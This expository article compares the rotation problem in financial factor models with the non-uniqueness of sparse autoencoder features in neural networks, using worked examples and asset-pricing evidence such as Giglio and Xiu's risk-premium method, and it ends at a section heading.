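# Rotation and identifiability in financial factor models and learned neural-network features

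## Factor models, sparse autoencoders and the problem of non-unique axes

A factor model uses statistics to describe many measured quantities in terms of a few hidden ones, called factors. In finance, the measured quantities are usually returns on stocks or stock portfolios, and the factors are variables that move many returns together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does a related job for artificial neural networks. Researchers train this small network to break a larger network's internal activity into features, hoping that each feature will match a recognisable concept.

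Factor models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each produce a list of units, but that list is not the only one that fits. An analyst can replace a set of factors with mixtures of those factors without worsening the fit, and two SAE training runs on the same activity can produce different features. It is therefore unclear whether any set of factors or features is a canonical basis, meaning the right set rather than one of many equivalent descriptions.

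Researchers take roughly four positions on non-unique axes. Some hold that only the space the units span matters, and that the choice of axes within it is a convenience. Others hold that reasonable statistical assumptions single out one set of units. A third group argues that something outside the data has to fix the units, and a fourth treats any set of units as a tool and judges it by how well it serves its purpose. The disagreement starts from fairly simple algebra.

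### The factor model and its rotations

For n assets and k factors the model is

r = μ + Bf + e

Here r is the list of returns on n assets over one period, such as a day or a month, and μ is the list of expected returns. f contains the k factors, measured as departures from their averages, and e is the noise specific to each asset. B is a table with one row per asset and one column per factor. Its entries, called loadings, record how strongly each asset responds to each factor. Huberman and Wang (2005) write the model in this form in *Arbitrage Pricing Theory* and take n to be much larger than k.

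The attraction is economy. The covariance matrix of 500 assets, which records how each return varies and how each pair moves together, has 125,250 separate entries. Three factors need 1,500 loadings and 500 noise variances. If the factors are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the noise is independent across assets, then

Cov(r) = BBᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ holds the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, explain, all the dependence between different assets then comes from BBᵀ.

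Now take any invertible k × k matrix G and insert it, with its inverse, between the loadings and the factors:

Bf = (BG)(G⁻¹f)

The right-hand side is a factor model with new loadings BG and new factors G⁻¹f. It gives the same return for every asset in every period, so data on returns cannot distinguish the two versions. Statisticians call this freedom to choose G "rotation", although G may also stretch and skew the factors. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) shows that the same problem arises in a wider family of models that covers yes-or-no answers and counts, because there too the loadings and factors affect the data only through their product. The paper notes that an analyst needs at least k² restrictions to remove this freedom, since G has k² free entries.

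Requiring the k factors to be uncorrelated with unit variance supplies k(k+1)/2 of the k² restrictions needed to fix the axes. The remaining k(k−1)/2 correspond to orthogonal rotations, which turn the axes without changing lengths or angles. Two factors leave one free angle, and five leave ten. Cui and Xu quote an objection to requiring uncorrelated factors from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1947 saw no more reason to require that mental traits be uncorrelated than to require it of height and weight.

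In an example with four assets, A and B are banks, C and D are mining companies, and two uncorrelated factors with unit variance, one for each industry, drive the returns. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a market factor, which is the sum of the industry factors divided by √2, and a spread between the industries, which is the mining factor minus the bank factor, divided by √2.

| Asset | Bank factor | Mining factor | Market factor | Spread factor |
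|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bank) | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| B (bank) | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| C (miner) | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| D (miner) | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The covariance of A and B is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 using the industry factors and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 using the market and spread factors. The covariance of A and C is 0 using the industry factors and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 using the market and spread factors. All the other entries match too, and the noise variances are the same, so the two descriptions give the same covariance matrix.

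The two descriptions would lead an analyst to tell different stories. Suppose that on some day the bank factor rises by 2 and the mining factor does not move. In the other description, the market factor rises by 1.41 and the spread factor falls by 1.41. An analyst using the first description would report a good day for banks, while one using the second would report a rising market in which miners lagged. Under both descriptions, the predicted gain before noise is 2 for A and B and zero for C and D.

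Rotating the factors and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the model's covariance matrix unchanged, whatever distribution the factors have. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the rotated factors also meet every assumption the original ones met, including independence, so the symmetry is exact. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, stress that independent factors with any other distribution break this symmetry. Some rules for choosing a rotation make use of this fact.

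### From mental tests to asset prices

The method comes from psychology, where Thurstone and others developed it in the 1930s and 1940s to reduce many test scores to a few dimensions, with each dimension meant to stand for a scientifically meaningful category. Rohe and Zeng give the example of students who sit an exam with many questions. An analyst summarises the answers in two dimensions, rotates the axes by some rule, looks at which questions load on which axis, and only then names one axis linguistic intelligence and the other logical-mathematical intelligence.

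Charles Spearman, an earlier pioneer of intelligence testing, and many others objected to the rotation step. In 1956 the statisticians T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin made the objection precise by proving that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are normally distributed. Rohe and Zeng quote a modern version from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asks, if the factors can be rotated freely without consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Textbooks repeat the theorem but also report that rotation often helps in practice.

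In finance, factor models acquired a theory of prices as well. Stephen Ross's arbitrage pricing theory of 1976 connects an asset's loadings with its expected return. The intuition, as Huberman and Wang set it out, begins with a world without asset-specific noise. There, two portfolios with the same loadings carry exactly the same risk. If their expected returns differed, an investor could buy one, sell the other, and make a profit with no outlay and no risk. Ruling out such trades forces expected returns into a straight-line relation with the loadings:

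μᵢ = λ₀ + bᵢ₁λ₁ + … + bᵢₖλₖ

With noise, the argument works only when there are many assets, so that the asset-specific parts of returns average out in a large portfolio. The pricing relation is then approximate. The sum of squared pricing errors must stay below a fixed bound as the number of assets grows, so only a few assets can have large errors.

The coefficient λⱼ is the risk premium of factor j, the extra expected return that investors earn per unit of exposure to it. In the four-asset example, suppose λ₀ is 2 percent and the bank and mining factors have premia of 3 and 1 percent. Banks then return 5 percent on average and miners 3 percent. On the rotated axes, the market factor has a premium of 2.83 percent and the spread factor has a premium of −1.41 percent. The expected returns are the same, but the two descriptions give different lists of the risks that the market rewards.

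A second way to express prices uses the stochastic discount factor (SDF), a single random variable M. The price of any asset is the average of its payoff multiplied by M. M is high when investors value an extra unit of money most. Huberman and Wang derive it from the choices of an investor who weighs consumption now against consumption later. The premium on a factor f is then −E[fM]/E[M], where E denotes an average, so a factor that tends to be high in good times, when M is low, earns a positive premium. If M is a linear function of the factors, the straight-line relation between loadings and expected returns holds exactly.

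The theory does not specify the factors. Huberman and Wang conclude that every test of it is a joint test of the pricing relation and the chosen factors, and they see the large number of factors in the literature as a sign that a definitive insight is missing. Giglio, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *Factor Models, Machine Learning, and Asset Pricing*, distinguish three approaches. Some researchers treat the factors as observed, for instance growth in industrial production, and estimate only the loadings. Others, especially practitioners, treat the loadings as observed characteristics of firms and estimate the factors. In both cases the researcher chooses the axes. The third approach treats both factors and loadings as hidden and estimates them from the data, and here the rotation problem arises in full.

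Even the premise that there are few factors is disputed. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *APT or "AIPT"?*, found that nonlinear models with far more factors than base assets described returns outside the training sample much better than simpler standard models did. In a later version, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) state that the data contradict the conjecture that there are few factors. Their work concerns how well large models price assets, while the rotation algebra above is for the standard case of few factors and many assets.

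### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The obvious first step in finding out what the activations encode is to examine one neuron at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

Rotation could partly explain why single neurons respond to several concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two concepts stored along perpendicular directions. If these directions coincide with the neuron axes, each neuron tracks one concept. If they are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but no information is lost because the rotation can be reversed. The earlier example of banks and miners works the same way, with assets in place of neurons.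 Mixed responses therefore depend partly on the coordinate system and do not by themselves show how the network stores its concepts.

Most work on features rests on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. In symbols,

x ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_d w_d

where x is the activation vector, wⱼ is the direction of concept j, and sⱼ is how strongly concept j is present in the input. Apart from the notation this is a factor model, with the strengths as factors and the directions as columns of loadings. The hypothesis does not cover everything. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities vary along curves, and that a language model may arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle.

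The two settings differ in the number of terms. A layer with m neurons can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, while a language model presumably deals with far more than m concepts. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. The definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoding procedure still recover the strength of each feature to within a stated tolerance.

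In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single neuron whose activation is the first feature minus the second. The activation is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. A decoder made of rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, recovers both features correctly except when both are on and cancel out. If each feature is on independently in 1 percent of inputs, both are on in an average of one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for 99 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for half of the variance, however rare the features are.

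Features can share dimensions because they are rarely active at the same time. For example, suppose three non-negative features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A ReLU decoder recovers any one of them exactly if it is active alone, but if all three are equally strong, they sum to zero and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input.

A linear probe can also read a feature despite overlap, provided that the direction used to read the feature differs from the direction used to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions are not perpendicular. A probe for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction recovers the cat feature without interference. "The direction of a feature" can therefore mean either the reading direction or the writing direction, which an SAE stores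 in separate matrices.

### The sparse autoencoder

Conventional factor analysis cannot undo superposition, because it returns at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a list of directions, called a dictionary, with many more entries than the activations have dimensions, and reconstruct each activation from a few of those entries.

The best-known large example is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths,

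zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where uᵢ is the reading direction of feature i and bᵢ a threshold. The list of all the strengths for one input is its code. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions dᵢ, each weighted by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength in use and pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ for a reason that will look familiar. Without it, training could halve every strength, double every direction, and cut the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged. A small part of the factor model's freedom, the choice of scale, survives in the SAE until the objective removes it.

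The L1 penalty also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. A popular alternative, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero, so the user chooses the degree of sparsity directly. (Here k is the number of active features, not the number of factors.)

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One of the features that did responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

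Placed side by side, the two methods correspond as follows.

| | Factor model of returns | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | All returns in one period | All activations for one token |
| Observed coordinates | Assets | Dimensions of the layer |
| Hidden quantities | Factors | Feature strengths (the code) |
| Effect on the coordinates | A column of loadings | A direction in the dictionary |
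| Number of units | Usually far fewer than assets | Far more than dimensions |
| Restriction on the hidden quantities | Often uncorrelated, unit variance | Few active at a time |

### An exact symmetry and a crowd of near-ties

The problem is different in the last two rows. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate case, a linear autoencoder with no more units than dimensions and no sparsity rule. Training finds the best-fitting subspace but determines the directions inside it only up to an invertible matrix, just as in the factor model. Adding many more units and a sparsity rule removes this freedom, because mixing the features makes the code less sparse.

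Suppose, for example, that two concepts, French text and legal text, have perpendicular directions of unit length, that each has strength 1 when present, and, for simplicity, that strengths may be negative. In a batch of inputs, 100 contain exactly one of the concepts and 10 contain both. With one feature per concept, the strengths add up to 100 + 20 = 120. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, an input with one concept needs both new features, each at 0.707 in size, and an input with both concepts needs one feature at 1.41. Each input then adds 1.41 to the total, which comes to about 156. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the L1 penalty is lower on the original axes. A normal factor model has no term that differs between the two sets of axes.

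The same arithmetic shows that the axes with the lower sparsity penalty depend on how often the concepts occur together in the data, and are not always the axes a person would choose. If the number of inputs with both concepts rises from 10 to 100, the penalty is 300 for the original axes and 283 for the rotated ones. The rotated axes, a "French or legal" feature and a "which of the two" feature, have the lower penalty once there are more than about 71 joint appearances for every 100 solo ones.

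A real SAE can add directions as well as rotate them. A third feature for French legal text, pointing halfway between the other two, would let the SAE represent every input in the batch with one active feature. So a dictionary might contain two features or three, and the gain from the third depends on how common French legal text is and on what else the SAE could use that unit for. A dictionary with millions of entries involves an enormous number of such trade-offs, and in many of them the options are about equally good.

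This is why the problem with SAEs is that they have many nearly equal solutions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies the training problem mathematically, including the spurious minima where optimisation can stop. According to Shi and colleagues, the analysis shows that the objective fails to identify the features in some cases and itself produces defects in others. They add that such results apply to specified models and do not prove that every trained dictionary has these faults. Wang and colleagues report that learned features often vary with the seed, the number that sets the random starting point of a training run. The experiments on repeated fits measure how much the features vary.

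The alternatives to a fitted factor model form a continuous family. They all fit the data equally well, and one formula generates every member from any other, so an analyst knows what the data leave undetermined and can adopt a convention without worsening the fit. There is no such formula for a trained SAE. Another dictionary may have almost the same error but be unrelated to the first by any mixing matrix, and usually the only way to find it is to train again. However, because the two errors are not exactly equal, more data or a better objective might distinguish the dictionaries, whereas no number of returns can distinguish two rotations of a normal factor model.

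SAEs do keep a few exact symmetries. Renumbering the features changes nothing, and neither does rescaling them if the objective allows it. Reversing the signs of both a direction and its strength would also change nothing, but ReLU and the usual TopK designs don't allow negative strengths. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained dictionaries therefore often contain a direction and its near-opposite as separate features. A set of units counts as identifiable if the distribution of the data and the model's assumptions fix everything except order, sign and scale, which nobody regards as a serious difficulty.

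### The space, the axes, the code and the name

A claim that a factor or feature is real may be about the space that the units span, the axes within that space, the code assigned to each input, or the name that someone gives to an axis. Data can be enough to settle one of these claims but not another.

In a factor model, the space is the easiest part to identify, but the data do not always determine it. The example of the banks and miners took the noise variances as known. Suppose instead that each is 1 but the analyst has to estimate it. The only information on how A and B respond to the bank factor is their covariance, 1, and their variances, 2 each. Loadings of 1 and 1 fit, but so do loadings of 1.25 and 0.8 with noise variances of 0.44 and 1.36, and these span a different space. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues point out that each factor needs at least three non-zero loadings before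 the covariances can separate common movement from noise. Adding a third bank resolves the ambiguity here, because three covariances then determine three loadings. In general, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues complain that the literature often skips this step and treats identification as a matter of rotation alone.

An SAE dictionary with more directions than dimensions will normally span every activation the layer could produce. Competing dictionaries will too, so comparing their overall spans reveals little. It is more informative to compare which small groups of directions are active together. Nelson and colleagues picture the activations as a curved surface that the SAE covers with flat patches, each spanned by the few features active there.

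Rotation leaves the axes of a factor model undetermined. For SAEs, the equivalent question is whether repeated training returns the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition does not refer to "true" concepts, because nobody has access to those in a real network. An SAE that fails the test cannot reliably recover the true features, since two substantially different answers cannot both be close to the truth, but passing would not prove that the features are the network's own.

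Their definition is right to mention codes separately, because knowing the dictionary does not always determine the code. In a factor model with known loadings, estimating the factor values for one day is mostly a matter of averaging away noise. The average return of 100 banks like A, each with a noise variance of 1, gives the bank factor with an error variance of 0.01. In an SAE, more than one code can fit an input exactly, even with a known dictionary and no noise. With the French, legal and French-legal directions, for example, an input that contains French at strength 2 and legal text at strength 1 can be coded exactly as 2 units of French and 1 of legal, or as 1 unit of French and 1.41 of French-legal. Both codes use two features, so a TopK rule that allows two does not distinguish between them, although an L1 penalty would favour the second, at 2.41 against 3. Nelson and colleagues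 prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that keeps within a given error and uses every feature has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on a share of the inputs. Two research groups could therefore agree on every direction and still disagree about which features a particular sentence activates.

People usually name an axis last, after looking at the results. The evidence for a name can be good. For each feature they highlighted, Templeton and colleagues checked whether the concept was reliably present when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature's strength changed the model's behaviour accordingly. To help with the first check, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages fitted the proposed description on a scale from 0 to 3. But tests of this kind only show whether a label suits a given axis.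 In the four-asset example, "bank factor" and "mining factor" accurately label one pair of axes, "market factor" and "spread factor" accurately label the other, and both pairs fit the returns equally well.

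## The view that only the space matters, not the axes

One view is that analysts need not choose between "bank and mining" and "market and spread" as the right pair of factors. It treats the factor space, meaning all linear mixtures of the factors, as a fact about the market, and the axes as only a way of writing that space down. Similarly, turning the grid on a map changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns.

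The case for this view is strong. Both descriptions give every portfolio the same average return and risk, so returns cannot determine the choice of axes and no investment decision depends on it. Any question whose answer changes with the axes is therefore about notation. The view also leaves much of what people want to know answerable, because many questions that seem to be about individual factors have the same answer under any rotation.

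### How many factors are priced

A factor is "priced" if its risk premium is not zero. Suppose the bank and mining factors in the four-asset example both have premia of 3 percent, and one unit of each factor is a return of 10 percent, so each has a standard deviation of 10 percent. After the 45-degree rotation, the market factor has a premium of (3 + 3)/√2 = 4.24 percent and the spread factor has a premium of (3 − 3)/√2 = 0. The analyst who uses the bank and mining factors therefore finds two priced factors, while the analyst who uses the market and spread factors finds one.

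| | Bank and mining axes | Market and spread axes |
|---|---|---|
| Premia | 3% and 3% | 4.24% and 0% |
| Number of priced factors | 2 | 1 |
| Expected return of bank A above the risk-free rate | 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3% | 0.707 × 4.24 − 0.707 × 0 = 3% |
| SDF, scaled to average 1 | 1 − 0.3 × bank − 0.3 × mining | 1 − 0.424 × market |
| Best attainable Sharpe ratio | √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424 | √(0.424² + 0²) = 0.424 |

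The two formulas for the SDF give the same number every day, since the market factor is the sum of the other two factors, divided by √2. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The figure in the table is for an investor who holds enough assets for the asset-specific noise to average out.

The number of priced factors depends even more on the choice of axes. An analyst can always rotate the axes until one points in the direction given by the premia, and that axis then carries the whole premium. With the earlier premia of 3 and 1 percent, a rotation of 18.4 degrees gives 3.16 percent and zero, while another gives 2.24 percent on each axis. *An Empirical Investigation of the Arbitrage Pricing Theory* (Roll and Ross, 1980) reports at least three and probably four priced factors in individual equity returns from 1962 to 1972.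 A defender of this view would reply that the number means little until someone specifies the axes.

Rotation cannot change whether all the premia are zero or how many dimensions the space has. The number of dimensions is hard to determine for other reasons. Dhrymes, Friend and Gultekin (1984), in *A Critical Reexamination of the Empirical Evidence on the Arbitrage Pricing Theory*, found more factors as they analysed more securities.

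### The premium of an observed factor

Investors usually want to know whether exposure to something they can name, such as industrial production or market liquidity, earns a premium, rather than whether exposure to "factor 2" does. Giglio and Xiu (2021), in *Asset Pricing with Omitted Factors*, showed that this question can be answered even if nobody knows the true factors, and that rotating the factors does not change the answer. Their result is the best evidence that an analyst can often do without the axes, though they do not argue that axes are meaningless.

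Their model has two equations. The first is the factor model from the previous section, with expected returns written as loadings times premia:

r = βγ + βv + u

Here r is the list of excess returns, meaning returns above the risk-free rate, β holds the loadings, v the hidden factors, γ their premia and u the asset-specific noise. The second equation connects an observed variable g with the hidden factors:

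g = δ + ηv + z

where δ is a constant, η is the list of g's exposures to the hidden factors, and z is measurement error unrelated to them. Giglio and Xiu define the premium of g as the expected excess return on a portfolio with an exposure of 1 to g and zero to all other factors. In this model it equals ηγ. In words, multiply g's exposure to each hidden factor by that factor's premium and add up the results.

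Now replace the hidden factors v with mixtures Hv, where H is any invertible matrix. For both equations to remain true, the exposures of g must become ηH⁻¹ and the premia must become Hγ. Their product is

(ηH⁻¹)(Hγ) = ηγ

Returns can identify the product of η and γ, but not either one separately. Suppose an index of credit conditions has an exposure of 0.8 to the bank factor and 0.4 to the mining factor. With premia of 3 percent each, its premium is 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 percent. On the rotated axes, its exposures are 0.849 to the market and −0.283 to the spread, and its premium is 0.849 × 4.24 − 0.283 × 0 = 3.6 percent.

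This result is less obvious than the algebra makes it look, because ordinary regression coefficients don't behave this way. *Inference on Risk Premia in the Presence of Omitted Factors* (Giglio and Xiu, 2017) makes the comparison in general terms. For example, suppose Y = 2X + 3Z and a researcher can observe X and the sum X + Z, but not Z. X and X + Z span the same space as X and Z, yet regressing Y on X and X + Z gives X a coefficient of −1 instead of 2. Similarly, an asset's exposure to g in a factor model changes when an analyst chooses different control factors, but the premium of g does not, because the changes in exposures and premia cancel. This also follows from the fact that the premium is minus the covariance of g with the SDF (scaled to average 1), since neither g nor the SDF depends on the axes.

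The method built on this result has three steps. First, an analyst runs principal component analysis, which finds the mixture of returns with the largest variance, then the uncorrelated mixture with the next largest, and so on. If the factors are strong enough, the leading components are an unknown rotation of the true factors, and the method works whichever rotation it is. Second, the analyst regresses the assets' average returns on their loadings on the components, which gives the components' premia. Third, the analyst regresses g on the components over time, which gives g's exposures and discards the measurement error. Multiplying the exposures by the premia gives the premium of g.

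The older two-pass method estimates each asset's exposure to g and a few chosen control factors, then regresses average returns on those exposures. The result can be badly wrong if the controls leave out part of the space.

### An application to 647 portfolios

Giglio and Xiu applied their method to monthly returns from 1976 to 2010 on 647 portfolios of US stocks, government and corporate bonds, and currencies. They used seven components, which explained 59 percent of the differences in average returns between portfolios. Thirteen components explained 68 percent.

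Some observed factors are portfolios, so their estimated premiums can be checked directly against their average excess returns. Momentum, a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers, earned 0.69 percent a month on average. The two-pass estimate of its premium was −2.01 percent with no controls, 0.20 percent controlling for the market, and 0.71 percent controlling for three standard factors (market, size and value). The three-step estimate was 0.49 percent, with a standard error of 0.23. For the market portfolio, both the average return and the three-step estimate were 0.51 percent.

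Giglio and Xiu describe their estimates for traded factors as generally close to the factors' average returns, but there are exceptions. A strategy that buys high-quality companies and sells low-quality ones earned an average of 0.44 percent a month, against an estimate of 0.06. One that favours stocks with low market exposure earned 0.94 percent, against an estimate of 0.57. The seven components captured 84 percent of the variation in the first strategy's returns and 47 percent in the second's, so some of what these strategies earn may come from outside the recovered space.

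For a variable that nobody can trade, the share of its variation that the components explain indicates how much of it shows up in asset returns.

| Observed factor | Share explained by the seven components | Premium significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 2.25% | No |
| Aggregate consumption growth | 4.07% | No |
| Consumption growth of stockholders | 2.50% | Yes |
| Three summaries of 279 economic and financial series | 2.34%, 4.05%, 6.60% | Only the first |
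| Market liquidity | 12.11% | Yes |
| Two measures of the finances of intermediaries | 69.05%, 51.99% | Yes, both |

Industrial production, both consumption series and the three economic summaries were therefore mostly noise, meaning variation that these returns do not reflect. Industrial production may still accurately measure what factories make. Giglio and Xiu note that a low share could also mean the portfolios do not span the variable, or that seven components are too few.

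As a further check, they included four series with no plausible link to the stock market: temperatures in New York, global temperatures, the El Niño cycle and the number of sunspots. Two-pass regressions gave large and statistically significant premia for three of the four. The three-step method gave premia indistinguishable from zero for all four.

### Probes that read the whole representation

Neural networks offer a close parallel. A linear probe predicts whether a concept is present by taking a weighted sum aᵀz of the numbers in a representation z. Turn the axes with an orthogonal matrix Q, so that the representation becomes z′ = Qᵀz. A probe with weights Qᵀa then gives exactly the same predictions, because

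(Qᵀa)ᵀz′ = aᵀQQᵀz = aᵀz

Rotation also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so a training penalty on that sum is the same for both sets of axes. The choice of axes does affect a probe that is allowed to read only a few coordinates. If one coordinate records French text and another records legal text, a probe can detect French from the first coordinate alone. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate alone accounts for only half of the variance in the French signal, assuming that the two signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the probe must read both coordinates to recover all of it.

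*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this algebra to explain an experiment. The researchers trained two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five generations, each on text that the previous generation had written. For comparison, they trained copies on real text for the same number of steps. They then adapted an SAE from the original model to each new generation. In Pythia, the adapted SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as in the comparison model, and probes that read all the SAE features lost little or nothing. Probes limited to the best one, two or five features did worse, and the loss was greatest with a single feature. The information remained but had spread over more features. Gemma showed no such lasting loss after adaptation.

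The algebra is exact only for a linear autoencoder, which Gupte and colleagues use as a simplified stand-in for an SAE. It shows that rotation can cause such spreading, but not that it did so in Pythia. The space-only view is enough for testing whether a network represents a concept, since a probe trained on the full activations needs no dictionary. But their Pythia results show a loss that the full probe cannot detect, and it matters to anyone who wants to inspect features one at a time.

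A deeper limitation of the space-only view is that someone must name the variable of interest in advance. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples already labelled with the concept, just as Giglio and Xiu need a series for g. The view gives good answers about variables that people can already name, but much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might find features nobody thought to look for.

### When part of the space is missing

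The invariance result holds under any rotation of the factors, but only if none of them is missing. Principal component analysis ranks mixtures of factors by variance, so it can miss a factor that carries a large premium but causes little variance. Giglio and Xiu assume that the hidden factors are pervasive, meaning that most assets have more than negligible exposure to each. A weak factor, one to which the assets have little exposure, may be impossible to separate from noise.

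Suppose the example also has a third hidden factor, uncorrelated with the others and with a premium of 2 percent. If the credit index has an exposure of 0.5 to it, the index's true premium is 4.6 percent. An analyst whose components miss the third factor will still estimate 3.6 percent, and rotating the two recovered factors will not change that estimate. This error is separate from the ordinary sampling error in estimating the space, which also affects strong factors.

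Anatolyev and Mikusheva (2018), in *Factor models with many assets*, object that Giglio and Xiu in effect assume that no weak factors are needed for pricing. Anatolyev and Mikusheva cite Martin Lettau and Markus Pelger, who constructed factors that principal components cannot find. These weak factors had Sharpe ratios twice as high as those of the factors that principal components did find, and adding them reduced pricing errors on new data.

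Giglio and Xiu have a partial answer. They argue that fundamental economic shocks do seem to be pervasive, since stock and bond markets react strongly to central bank and government policy, but that the series used to measure those shocks are often weak. Their method tolerates a weak observed variable, as the sunspot example shows, because the weakness appears as a low exposure in the third step. They also got similar results when they chose the components partly for their ability to explain average returns, much as Lettau and Pelger do. This supports their particular estimates, but a weak hidden factor would still violate the assumption.

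In a later paper, *Test Assets and Weak Factors*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang (2025) change the method itself. They select the assets that are informative about the factor of interest, extract a component from them, remove its influence, and repeat. In an earlier version, Giglio and colleagues explain that a factor's strength is a property of the set of assets under study rather than of the factor itself. A factor that is barely detectable among 647 portfolios may be strong among 50 well-chosen ones. This makes the new method possible, but it also weakens the claim that the space is simply a fact about the market, because the space an analyst recovers depends on which assets are included.

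### Returns that common factors do not explain

An even more serious possibility is that the common factors, even when fully recovered, do not account for average returns. Lopez-Lira and Roussanov (2022) tested this in *Do Common Factors Really Explain the Cross-Section of Stock Returns?* using portfolios with no exposure to the factors. In the four-asset example, buying bank A and selling the same amount of bank B cancels the bank and mining exposures, and therefore the market and spread exposures too. A portfolio with no exposure on one set of axes has none after any rotation, so the test does not require choosing a rotation. Arbitrage pricing theory implies that such a portfolio should earn nothing above the risk-free rate if it contains enough stocks.

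Each month, Lopez-Lira and Roussanov estimated every stock's loadings on 50 components from a year of daily returns and forecast how those loadings would change. They also used a machine-learning method, trained only on past data, to forecast each stock's return from 62 characteristics of the company and its shares. They built two portfolios that bought stocks with high forecast returns and sold stocks with low ones. One was unhedged, and the other had zero forecast exposure to each of the 50 components.

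From 1974 to 2014 both portfolios earned about 0.7 percent a month. Hedging removed much of the risk but almost none of the return, so the Sharpe ratio doubled from 0.75 to 1.51, compared with 0.39 for the stock market. Portfolios that tracked the largest components, with equal amounts bought and sold, had Sharpe ratios close to zero. But when the weights had to add up to one, as they do for someone who simply owns shares, the first five tracking portfolios had Sharpe ratios between 0.5 and 0.65, and the first closely followed the market.

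The hedged portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.32 before 2000 to 0.44 in 2000–2014, when the portfolio earned about 0.25 percent a month. The lower ratio was still about twice the market's. In slides with data up to 2021, Lopez-Lira and Roussanov reported a ratio of 0.79 for the years since 2000, against 0.46 for the market.

At a conference, Guofu Zhou of Washington University in St. Louis asked whether the paper's results would hold with other forecasts of returns and suggested that momentum might explain them (Zhou 2022, *Discussion*). Momentum returns are correlated from one period to the next, so factors without such correlation are unlikely to explain them, and hedging against those factors could leave momentum in the portfolio. The evidence in the slides suggests that neither the choice of forecast nor momentum explains much of the results. When the hedge also covered five factors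 based on company characteristics, a simple linear forecast gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.97, compared with 2.31 for the main method. After adjustment for momentum and five other standard factors, the main hedged portfolio still earned 0.82 percent a month, compared with 0.92 percent before adjustment.

Other researchers have found that factors explain average returns well, which seems to contradict this. Lopez-Lira and Roussanov argue that the results differ because the researchers extracted different factors. In earlier work, Bryan Kelly, Seth Pruitt and Yinan Su tied each stock's loadings to the company's characteristics. Their factors explained 19 percent of the variation in returns, against 33.8 percent for ordinary principal components, but they predicted differences in average returns and the ordinary components did not. If that is right, the space that best describes how stocks move together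 differs from the one that best describes their average returns, so the view that only the space matters doesn't settle which space to use.

A defender of the view could reply that the hedge covered only the strongest factors. The 50 components explained about half of the variance of individual stock returns, so the supposedly neutral portfolio might still be exposed to a weak factor with a high premium, of the kind Lettau and Pelger describe. But the Sharpe ratio stayed roughly the same whether the hedge covered 25 components or 100, so the factor would have to be too weak for even 100 components to capture. Even if someone found it, its premium alone would not show whether investors were being paid for risk or had mispriced the stocks.

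## Statistical rules that fix the axes of a factor model

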